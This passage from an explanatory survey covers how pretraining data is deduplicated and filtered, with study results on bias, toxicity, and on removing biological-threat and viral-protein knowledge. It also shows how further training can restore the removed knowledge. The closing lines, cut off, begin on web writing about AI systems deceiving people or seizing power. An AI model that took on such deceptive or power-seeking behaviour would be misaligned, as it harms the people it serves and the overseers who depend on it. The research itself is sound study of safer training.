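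The simplest methods look for exact copies. The pipeline in *CCNet* (2019) converts each paragraph to lower case, replaces numbers with a placeholder, strips punctuation and accents, and computes a short code called a hash from the result. If two paragraphs have the same hash, the pipeline removes one. Repeated paragraphs made up 70% of the text, and many of them were navigation menus and cookie warnings.

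Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched for passages that recur inside otherwise different documents. They joined all the documents into one long sequence and sorted every position alphabetically by the text that follows it. Sorting puts repeated passages next to each other, so a single pass finds every repeat of 50 tokens or more. C4 still contained one 61-word passage about wedding designs 61,036 times, although its makers had already removed duplicates.

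### Near-copies

Many copies differ in a few words. In C4, Lee and colleagues found flight advertisements that were identical except for the cities, dates and number of flights. Developers usually find such pages with MinHash, which treats a document as a set of word sequences, typically five words long. The overlap *J* between two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. If each has 350 sequences and they share 300, *J* is 300/400, or 0.75.

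Comparing every pair directly would take far too long, so MinHash compares short signatures instead. A hash function assigns each sequence a number that is effectively random, and the signature records the smallest number in the document. Any sequence in either document is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the two documents record the same value with probability *J*. Developers repeat this with many hash functions and arrange the results in *b* bands of *r* values. Two documents match if they agree on every value in at least one band, which happens with probability

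$$P(\text{match}) = 1 - (1 - J^r)^b$$

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 bands of 8 values. If two documents overlap by 75%, a given band is identical in both with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. All 14 bands differ with probability 0.90¹⁴, or about 0.23, so the documents match 77% of the time. They match 5% of the time at 50% overlap and about 99% of the time at 85%. If A matches C and B matches C, all three documents go into one group, and one of them, chosen at random, is kept.

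MinHash weights all words equally. Replacing ten scattered words in a 400-word page changes about 50 of its word sequences and leaves an overlap of about 0.78, so MinHash will probably treat a page about another species in the same template as a duplicate. Most templated pages are worthless, but species pages that differ only in name, size and habitat contain the details a model needs to tell those species apart.

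### Duplicates in meaning

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, wanted to catch items with the same content but different pixels or words, such as two crops of one photograph. Their method has four steps:

1. An existing model, CLIP for images, turns every item into an embedding.
2. K-means divides the embeddings into clusters, 50,000 of them for a set of 440 million LAION images. Searching only within clusters reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of tens of thousands.
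3. Within each cluster, two items count as duplicates if their cosine similarity is at least 1 − *ε*.
4. From each group of duplicates, the method keeps the item least similar to the cluster's centre and drops the rest.

Even with *ε* below 0.001, 30% of the images had a duplicate. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon.

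As *ε* rises, the method starts removing different pictures of similar things, such as photos of two golden retrievers in different parks. This thins out the dense regions of the embedding space, much as hierarchical clustering does, and again the embedding model determines which regions are dense.

Removing half of the images halved the training time and lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 68.7% to 68.3%, while average accuracy on 24 datasets rose from 54.1% to 54.6%. Accuracy on individual datasets sometimes changed much more. With 37% of the images removed, it rose by 15.3 points on handwritten digits, fell by 6.4 points on one set of aerial photographs, and rose by 3.7 points on a set of satellite images.

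The fourth step determines whether the typical or the unusual member of a group is kept. Abbas and colleagues tried both, as well as a random choice, and ImageNet accuracy stayed between 66.7% and 66.9%. Developers have therefore felt free to use other criteria. NVIDIA's *Semantic Deduplication*, the documentation for a curation tool, describes keeping the least typical item. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes keeping the video with the highest resolution, and an experiment in *DataComp* (2023) kept the image with the highest CLIP score, which probably favours typical pictures. But ImageNet tests how well models name objects, and the choice matters more for pictures of people.

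### Which pictures of people survive

In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained three CLIP models. The first used the 375 million pairs of LAION-400M that were still online, the second used the half that SemDeDup kept, and the third used a half chosen by the researchers' own rule. The three models scored within a percentage point of each other on six standard tests of classification and retrieval.

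To compare how the models treated different groups, the researchers used FACET, a set of photographs of people labelled with 52 classes, mostly occupations. For each class they measured how often the model recognized, say, a nurse with a masculine appearance and one with a feminine appearance, and took the difference. The table gives the average difference across classes and the largest one, in percentage points:

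| Comparison | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Gender, largest | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Skin tone, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Skin tone, largest | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and younger, largest | 26.8 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older, average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
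| Middle-aged and older, largest | 25.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |

SemDeDup made both gender measures worse. For skin tone, it raised the average difference but lowered the largest. For age, it lowered all four figures.

A second test used the models to search a set of face photographs for phrases such as "a photo of a smart person" and examined the top 1,000 results. With the model trained on all the data, the less favoured gender fell about 15% short of its share of the set. The shortfall was about 20% with SemDeDup and about 17% with FairDeDup. For race and age, SemDeDup reduced the most favoured group's advantage but increased the least favoured group's disadvantage.

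FairDeDup changes only the choice of survivor. Slyman and colleagues wrote captions for 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity, and used CLIP to turn each combination into an embedding *P_c*. Within each cluster, the algorithm tracks how similar the images kept so far are to each *P_c* on average, a figure written here as *s̄_c*. For the next group of duplicates, *G*, it finds the combination with the lowest average and keeps the image closest to it:

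$$c^* = \arg\min_c \bar{s}_c, \qquad x^* = \arg\max_{x \in G} s(x, P_{c^*})$$

If the images already kept from a cluster of medical staff mostly show young men, FairDeDup might next keep one of an older woman. When Slyman and colleagues ran both methods on FACET's labelled images, the share of people outside the majority gender group fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup, but only to 32.3% with FairDeDup.

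The rule also repaired only part of the damage in the trained models. Average gender differences stayed larger than in the model trained on all the data, and the average difference between middle-aged and younger people grew. It can't balance a group that k-means has already split, for example into one cluster of male dancers and one of female dancers, and it relies on CLIP's representation of what people in each group look like.

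The comparison with the full dataset also has a weakness, because shorter training could explain some of SemDeDup's effect on gender. The models trained on the two halved datasets got half as many training steps as the model trained on the full one, and Slyman and colleagues report no model trained on a random half. The comparison between SemDeDup and FairDeDup avoids this problem because both models got the same number of steps.

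### Repetition that carries information

The 318,000 error icons reflect how websites work, and a model learns nothing useful from the extra copies. Other repetition reflects what people value or often encounter. For example, readers repost a good article, and thousands of tourists separately photograph the same tower. Deleting those repeats discards evidence of how common or important something is.

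To build the FineWeb text dataset, Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, starting with the newest and working backwards. This reduced the dataset from about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion and removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots. Yet models trained on the result did little better than models trained on text with all its duplicates.

To find out why, the researchers trained two models on text from a 2013 snapshot. They trained one on the tenth that had survived and the other on the discarded text, after removing duplicates within the discarded text. The discarded text gave better results. The surviving text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

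The order of removal helps explain this. A 2013 page that was still online years later was kept only in a newer snapshot, so the 2013 snapshot was left mostly with pages that had disappeared or changed. More generally, if developers deduplicate each snapshot separately, a page that appears in 50 snapshots counts 50 times as much as a page that appears in one, but the two count equally after global deduplication.

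Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing groups smaller than about 100 can do harm. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better models. Several milder methods applied across all snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address, made the results worse again.

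Repetition can still harm a model. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted a tenth of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied how many times each one appeared. A model with 344 million parameters did worst when it saw each repeated document roughly 155 times. At that point, it predicted new text only as well as a model trained without repeats using 67% as much computation. A model a tenth of the size did worst when it saw each repeated document about 1,400 times, so it seems to take fewer repeats to harm a larger model.

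FineWeb's experiments could easily have missed this drawback. The test models were trained on 350 billion tokens sampled from 20 trillion, whereas training on the whole dataset would include every copy of a page. Penedo and colleagues calculate that a sample of that size would rarely contain more than about eight copies of a page, even if all the snapshots were identical.

Some developers now take into account how many copies a document had without keeping them all. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers many languages, removes duplicates across all snapshots of a language and then repeats some documents according to how many copies they had. Even languages that gained little from deduplication benefited from this repetition. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes SoftDeDup, which gives common text a lower weight instead of deleting it. *CuraWeb* replaces a fixed similarity threshold with weighted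 votes for borderline cases, which removes fewer technical documents.

### Memorized text and images

The clearest benefit of deduplication is that models copy less of their training text. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 with and without duplicates, then generated 100,000 passages from each without a prompt. They counted a token as memorized if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that also occurred in the training text. Removing duplicates cut the share of memorized tokens from 1.9% to between 0.1% and 0.2%, and the models trained without duplicates predicted new text about as well or better.

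Deduplication reduces memorization only partly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that deduplicating C4 cut the memorized share from 3.6% to 1.2% among sequences that originally occurred fewer than 35 times. Deduplication did not help with sequences repeated more than about 100 times, perhaps because some copies escaped removal. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) found that researchers could extract only slightly less memorized text in total from Pythia models trained on deduplicated data.

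Memorization isn't always a fault. Lee and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't distinguish a leaked phone number from a famous quotation, and that removing repeated passages may delete a quotation's attribution while leaving the quotation. But the small LECAT model learned a rigid version of a category from repeated bare statements, so fewer verbatim repeats might also help a model generalize.

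OpenAI had a similar problem with images before it released DALL·E 2. It gave an earlier model 50,000 captions from the training data and found a few hundred cases in which the model reproduced the matching training image. Nearly all of these images were simple graphics, and every one had many near-duplicates in the dataset. One was a drawing of a clock that appeared repeatedly with the hands at different hours.

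Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI worried that this would hurt the model, because it might have learned to distinguish times of day from the same clocks that led it to memorize one drawing. Human raters slightly preferred the images from the model trained on deduplicated data, and a search of the images it generated from the same 50,000 captions found none copied from the training data. OpenAI does not report testing whether the model could still draw a clock showing a requested time.

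### Effects on what models represent

Face recognition, where each person is a category, provides a controlled test of how duplicates affect embeddings. Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Different Defects, Different Effects*, removed near-identical photographs of the same person from a set of 5.2 million images. This cut the set by 15.4% and raised average accuracy from 97.20% to 97.27%. Removing the same number of images from each person at random gave 97.18%. The model trained without the near-identical photographs also reached the original model's accuracy in about 24% fewer steps. In this case the copies added almost nothing to the categories, but the model learned from names attached to the photographs, and most foundation models train without such labels.

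Near-duplicates can matter more in language. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) merged nearly identical vocabulary entries, and the models did as badly as if they had lost 5–10% of their training data. Merging hurt performance because the model had learned differences between these entries. Their embeddings had an average similarity of only about 0.4, compared with 0.8 for artificial duplicates with identical meanings.

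For deduplication of whole documents, the most convenient comparison is Pythia, whose developers trained each size of model on both the original and the deduplicated text. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) found that deduplication reduced gender bias at 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters but increased it at 410 million and 12 billion. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) placed both versions of the 410-million-parameter model in the same class on a measure related to repetition. Neither result is strong evidence about deduplication alone, because the deduplicated text has only 207 billion tokens and training ran for about 300 billion, so those models were trained on the text almost one and a half times.

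A larger difficulty is that what counts as a duplicate depends on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared how training on a document and training on its translation would change a model's parameters. For weaker models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from unrelated English documents. For more capable models, they were consistently more alike, so a translation acted increasingly like a second copy.

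Kazdan and colleagues also trained models on limited pools of documents, using exact repeats as a proxy for documents that share the same meaning. Repetition barely harmed small models, but the harm grew quickly with model size, so a small trial run can make a repetitive dataset look safe. Removing translations to prevent this harm would have its own drawback, because a document that adds no new facts may still be one of the few examples of how its subject is described in a smaller language.

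## Removing toxic and hazardous material

Unlike deduplication, safety filters are meant to remove some kinds of content altogether. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filtering out sexual content, other "not safe for work" material, and sensitive personal information, and mentions plans for separate detectors of individual harms.

Developers have different goals for toxic and hazardous material. They usually want a model to recognize insults but not write them, so the model needs a clear category of insults. They would prefer that the model not know technical details that could help someone build a weapon. Removing examples might eliminate a category or leave a blurred version that is harder to control.

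### Fewer toxic examples, weaker recognition

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, researchers scored the documents in C4 with Perspective, a classifier trained on online comments labelled for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. For each of five score thresholds, they removed all documents above the threshold and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest.

Stricter filtering made the models less likely to write toxic text but worse at recognizing it. Every model received the same further training on labelled examples of hateful and offensive language before the recognition tests, so the difference must come from pretraining. On every recognition test, the best model was one whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove the *least* toxic documents.

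Strict filters also lowered scores on questions that had nothing to do with toxicity:

| Documents removed | Text kept | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Some of this loss may come from training on less text. But removing the least toxic 8% improved the scores, so it also matters which text is removed. Documents that Perspective rates as toxic are often well written. On average they scored higher for quality than the least toxic documents, and books were the most toxic source. When the researchers left books out of the Pile, another public dataset, the models wrote less toxic text and again became slightly worse at recognizing it.

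### Features that share dimensions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, propose an explanation based on how models store features. A feature is a property, such as whether a text is toxic, that a model represents as a direction in its internal activity. A model with *M* dimensions has room for only *M* directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Overlap makes a feature harder to control, because turning down toxicity, for example, also changes any feature that partly shares its direction.

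Li and colleagues measure the problem with an entanglement score, which is a feature's largest overlap with any other feature:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| v_i \cdot v_j \right|$$

Each *v* is a direction of length 1. The score is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if another feature lies along the same line.

Suppose a model represents three features as lines in two dimensions. If the lines are evenly spread, they are 60° apart and each feature has a score of 0.5. If two lines are only 30° apart and the third is 75° from both, the third feature's score falls to 0.26, but the other two rise to 0.87. When there are too few dimensions for the features, one feature can have a cleaner direction only if others become more entangled.

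For *N* features in *M* dimensions, the highest score can't be lower than

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

With 12 features in four dimensions, the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. No arrangement reaches it, because 12 lines in four dimensions can't all be equally far apart. The lowest achievable value is 0.5.

Li and colleagues trained a small four-dimensional network on sequences from three artificial sources, which contributed four features each, or 12 in total. When one source supplied much less data than the others, its features were more entangled. As the researchers increased that source's share, its features' entanglement scores fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8. Training therefore arranged the features much less efficiently than is geometrically possible.

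If filtering makes toxic text rare in the training data, the model's representation of toxicity may overlap with those of unrelated features. Adding toxic text might then give toxicity a more distinct direction in the model's representations and make it easier to suppress.

### Adding 4chan to the training text

To test this, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Every version got the same amount of clean text from C4. They then added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussion, raising the posts' share of the data in steps of 5% up to 25%. They trained each version twice.

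They then looked for toxicity inside the models. OLMo-1B has 384 attention heads, small components that combine information from different words. They trained a probe on each head's activity to separate toxic from harmless statements. The average probe was slightly more accurate, by about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, when the model's training data included 25% 4chan text than when it included none. The number of heads with especially accurate probes also grew, and those heads are the most useful for controlling the model.

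Steering, the control method, shifts the activity of the 30 chosen heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. The table compares a model trained only on C4 with one trained on 10% 4chan text. Perspective scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column shows each model's error in predicting ordinary web text. Lower numbers are better throughout.

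| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, with almost the same prediction loss. Its advantage was less consistent with heavier steering. Strong steering of the C4 model and medium steering of the 4chan model worsened prediction by similar amounts. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.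 The 4chan model was least toxic with strong steering, but this sharply raised its perplexity, from about 14 to 25.

Adding toxic text stopped helping once it made up about 10% of the pretraining data. Beyond that, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the C4 model. The turning point depends on the method. When Li and colleagues used direct preference optimization, a common form of post-training that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 38.9 with no 4chan text to 27.5 with 10% and 26.9 with 15%, then rose to 29.3 with 20%. Ordinary training on example answers reduced toxicity much less, from 39.3 to 37.5 at best.

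Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call it "a definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data. They used one small model and about 20 to 26 billion tokens, whereas developers now train on trillions. They measured entanglement only in the four-dimensional network, so the more accurate probes in OLMo-1B are indirect evidence that toxicity became less entangled there. 4chan is also an extreme source that differs from C4 in slang and style as well as toxicity. A version trained with the same amount of harmless forum text would help separate the effect of toxicity from those of slang and style, and control for the extra training that came with each addition of 4chan posts.

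The benefit also depends on the steering staying in place. Someone who runs an open model without it gets the more toxic version.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) provides some independent support. Models pretrained only on the text rated safest produced harmful output in 43.8% of attempts to elicit it, compared with 38.8% for models pretrained on unfiltered text. Adding unsafe text that had been rewritten to put the harmful content in context lowered the rate to 33.6%. All the models had been further trained on mathematics problems before testing. The benefit of rewriting suggests that the way training text presents harmful content matters, as the kind of story did for the small models that learned about valins. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also reports that adding good examples worked better than filtering alone.

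### Removing a body of knowledge

Filtering looks more successful when the target is specialized knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless midtraining documents that contained the terms, which lowered the share of midtraining documents removed to 5.0%.

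To measure what the models had failed to learn, the researchers used a public test of related but fairly harmless biology knowledge, with four possible answers to each question. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore made two new versions of the test. The first left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the second scored each answer separately without showing the model the alternatives. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and commonsense tests did not noticeably fall.

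Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic. A classifier removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers replaced it with other text so that both datasets had the same number of examples. Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of what the model had scored above chance:

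$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

Tests of harmless abilities, including chemistry and biology questions, showed no significant loss. The 33% reduction is a drop of only 2.9 points in a model that performed poorly on the subject to begin with.

The same experiments show how hard it is to judge a filter without training a model. A large model with written instructions was the best classifier at identifying hazardous text in a set of computer-generated documents. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the score of the model trained on that data rose slightly on the hazardous questions instead of falling.

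### What a model without medicine still knows

Neither of these studies looked closely at the categories that remained. Rathi and Radford (2026) did, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medical text as a harmless stand-in for hazardous material. They removed it from FineWeb-Edu while trying to keep the rest of biology, and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them.

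Removing words and phrases worked better than removing whole documents. With words and phrases removed from its training data, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Removing words and phrases slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology, but not of other subjects.

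In a free-form answer, one filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", a plausible sentence that puts a medical term in the wrong category. Yet a linear probe could distinguish medical from non-medical words in the filtered models almost as well as in an unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Probes trained to distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease did much worse on the filtered models.

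The filtered models therefore kept medicine as a broad category but lost some of the distinctions within it. Similarly, Saxe and colleagues' network learned broad distinctions before finer ones.

The broad category was enough for some kinds of control. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical words and phrases filtered out refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. But the model trained with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford warn that developers could probably train a filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but may not be able to train it to refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer those about another.

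### Viral proteins

Specialized biology models allow filtering to be tested on categories with much sharper boundaries, because databases record which organism each protein comes from. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. They compared models trained on all the data with models trained on data passed through one of four increasingly broad filters. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries.

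Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral sequences but hardly affected their predictions of other sequences. The researchers also compared the models' rankings of mutation effects with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the correlation improved by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest model trained on unfiltered data, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were removed from training. For non-viral proteins, it improved by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

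The loss also appeared inside the models. A linear probe used their internal activity to predict which distant parts of a protein touch each other. In the largest model, filtering out viral proteins lowered the probe's precision by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 points on non-viral ones.

These averages cover groups with very different losses. One viral family, which the unfiltered model predicted best, accounted for about 78% of the measured loss in sequence prediction. Broadening the filter also had diminishing returns. In models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed about 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but caused only 1.6 times as much loss on viral sequences.

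Maiwald and colleagues recovered almost all of the lost performance by training the filtered models further on the missing sequences. This took a modest amount of computing, though larger models needed more. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used this kind of filtering to justify releasing a model's weights, its learned parameters, for anyone to download. The protein results weaken that justification when the missing data are public.

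O'Brien and colleagues were more positive about durability. Their filtered language models withstood more than ten times as much further training on hazardous subjects as models with safeguards added in post-training. The two studies disagree less than it seems, because O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with fragile alternatives. They acknowledge that the amount of training their models withstood isn't large in absolute terms, and suggest that finding good data may be the bigger obstacle for an attacker. Chen and colleagues did not test durability.

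### Recognizing content and possessing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues try to explain why filtering would work for scientific knowledge but not for toxicity. They suggest that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies that require no such knowledge, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests.

An insult can consist entirely of ordinary words, as in "Go back where you came from." A model can learn those words from harmless text, so filtering out hostile uses of the phrase leaves the model able to produce it, but with fewer examples of when it is hostile. Filtering is more likely to keep a model from producing a particular laboratory result, because the model can't usually assemble it from text on other subjects.

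Rathi and Radford also argue that a filtered model can recognize medical text just by separating unfamiliar words from familiar ones, whereas recognizing toxic text requires distinguishing two uses of familiar words, which takes examples of both. Their probe results fit this account, since the filtered models also did poorly at distinguishing two kinds of unfamiliar text.

This would explain how both sets of results can be right. The medical experiment showed that a model can recognize a subject without having learned its details, and the early filtering experiments suggest that a model can produce toxic text without having a clear category of toxicity.

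This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the toxicity and knowledge studies used different models, datasets and tests. Researchers could test it by removing toxic text and medical text separately from the same corpus, training a model on each version, and measuring how well each model recognizes and produces both kinds of text. The distinction between toxicity and knowledge may also be less clear than the hypothesis assumes. Recognizing a coded slur, for instance, probably requires knowledge of what the code means, so filtering might remove knowledge of some kinds of toxicity as effectively as it removes knowledge of biology.

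### Inferring a category from what remains

A model can sometimes learn part of a category from text that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford note that OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on English documents, but it still learned some basic French from short phrases inside them. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents will either leave many such fragments or remove a lot of harmless text around them. This may be why removing individual words and phrases worked much better in the medical experiment.

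Filtered models can also get the missing information after training. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions along with a passage that contained the answer, and the models performed well. They had learned enough general language and biology to use information they couldn't supply themselves. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore do well on questions about the removed material.

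Without fragments or outside help, the model has to generalize from related examples, and the evidence on how well it can do this is mixed. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, performance fell mainly on those families, so the remaining ones were poor substitutes. But further training on measurements of non-viral proteins recovered part of the lost ability to rank viral mutations, raising the correlation with laboratory results from 0.141 to 0.214. An unfiltered model with the same further training still did much better. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) casts more doubt on filters for biology models, reporting that excluded knowledge can return quickly in some cases and that useful signals may already be present in a filtered model's representations.

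Image generators seem able to reconstruct much more. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes training generators only on images that safety classifiers had judged safe. Still, 13.6% of the generated pictures were unsafe after training on 6.69 million images that four classifiers had all accepted. The rate was 13.8% with 769,000 such images, and 23.1% with real photographs that one classifier had approved. Classifier mistakes in choosing the training images and judging the results could explain some of this. But a generator can also produce an unsafe picture by combining people, objects and poses that each appear in safe ones.

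Further training on attractive images that all four classifiers labeled safe made every generator produce unsafe pictures more often. *No Safe Dose* suggests that this training made the generators more capable and their pictures more realistic, so more of what they could already depict counted as unsafe.

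## Pretraining data and a model's values

Removing harmful text changes what a model knows and how well it recognizes harm. It is harder to tell whether curation also changes a model's values, the stable tendencies in what it treats as good, acceptable or worth doing. A model's choices show its values, such as whether it admits a mistake or hides it. A model needs some categories of right and wrong to choose consistently, and base models already seem to have several.

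### Moral categories in base models

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for these categories inside seven base models and their post-trained versions, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model about 200 short scenarios per concern and recorded its internal activity. For each concern they then calculated a direction:

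$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} h_j$$

Here *h* is the activity at the end of a scenario, *A* is the set of scenarios about one moral concern, such as loyalty, and *B* is a contrasting set about other moral concerns or breaches of etiquette.

To check the directions on ordinary writing, the researchers took Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern and measured the model's activity for each post along the matching direction. In all seven base models and for all five concerns, the labelled posts scored higher on average than the comparison posts, by a modest 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a gap of 0.71 means that a labelled post scores above a comparison post only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best, so they slightly overstate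 the separation.

The directions affect behaviour. When Yu and colleagues pushed a model's activity along one of them, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted steadily with the strength of the push in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe.

Post-training changed the directions with no clear pattern. It made care stand out more in one Llama model and weakened all five concerns in one Qwen model. It also made the directions more consistent from layer to layer in the two Llama models. In the smaller one, the share of cases across layers where moral posts fell on the wrong side of the comparison posts dropped from 33% to 4%. Yu and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the moral structure and post-training reorganizes it.

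They go further and say that the structure emerges from natural language alone, which their experiment can't establish. The developers of these models have not published the training text, and pretraining data now often includes text written by other models. Some of what a base model has learned about morality could therefore come from an earlier model's post-training.

### When "good" means several things

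People call a deed, a sentence and a watch "good" without confusing the three senses. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models also distinguish them. They took 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral and wrote four versions of each, with different numbers of grammatical errors. Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated across the resulting 68 sentences, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for the much larger Gemma 3 27B.

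Qwen confused morality with grammar mainly when rating grammar. Its moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly (0.97) and hardly depended on grammar. But on a grammar scale from −10 to +10, it gave −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water.

A second set of sentences mentioned an object of known price in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings and only 0.24 with the real prices. Some commercial models also mixed up morality and price, but none of those tested mixed up morality and grammar. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction inside the open models, the models' grammar and price ratings became more accurate, so the moral signal was interfering with both.

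Neither Cho and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues varied the training data, so their studies don't show which curation choice, if any, leads models to confuse morality with grammar. The training text might contribute. English uses "wrong" for both a lie and a misplaced comma, and Nava and Wyart's work on word co-occurrence suggests that this would create some overlap between the two categories. A filter that removed both abusive and badly written pages might strengthen the link. The degree of confusion tended to be similar within a model family, which suggests that it depends on how each developer trains its models. Models with more pretraining text confused morality and grammar less, but one family, Qwen3, seems to account for most of that trend.

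### Politics and culture in the corpus

A corpus also reflects the views of the people who wrote it. Yu and colleagues cite research suggesting that training mostly on English text tilts models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and that this tilt may persist in multilingual models. Their own steering experiments suggest that moral language can influence a model's politics. In surveys of people, loyalty, authority and sanctity matter more to conservatives, and steering models along moral directions shifted their answers about political ideology as those surveys would predict.

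Quality filters can change this mix unintentionally. The DCLM filter, for example, raised the share of text about politics. This is only a change in the data, though, and a larger share of political text doesn't necessarily favour one side.

The evidence on outputs is better when researchers change the corpus. Swapping the genders in training text reduced small models' preference for stereotypes. Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, gave very different moral judgments from a modern model, but the two also differed in size and post-training. To isolate the effect on values, researchers have to train otherwise similar models on text that differs in what it presents as good behaviour. Two recent projects have done this for the behaviour of AI systems.

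### Stories about AI

The web contains a great deal of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, from science fiction to technical papers on safety. A language model that developers tell to answer as an AI assistant might draw on those descriptions to work out how an AI behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this idea with four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens in midtraining:

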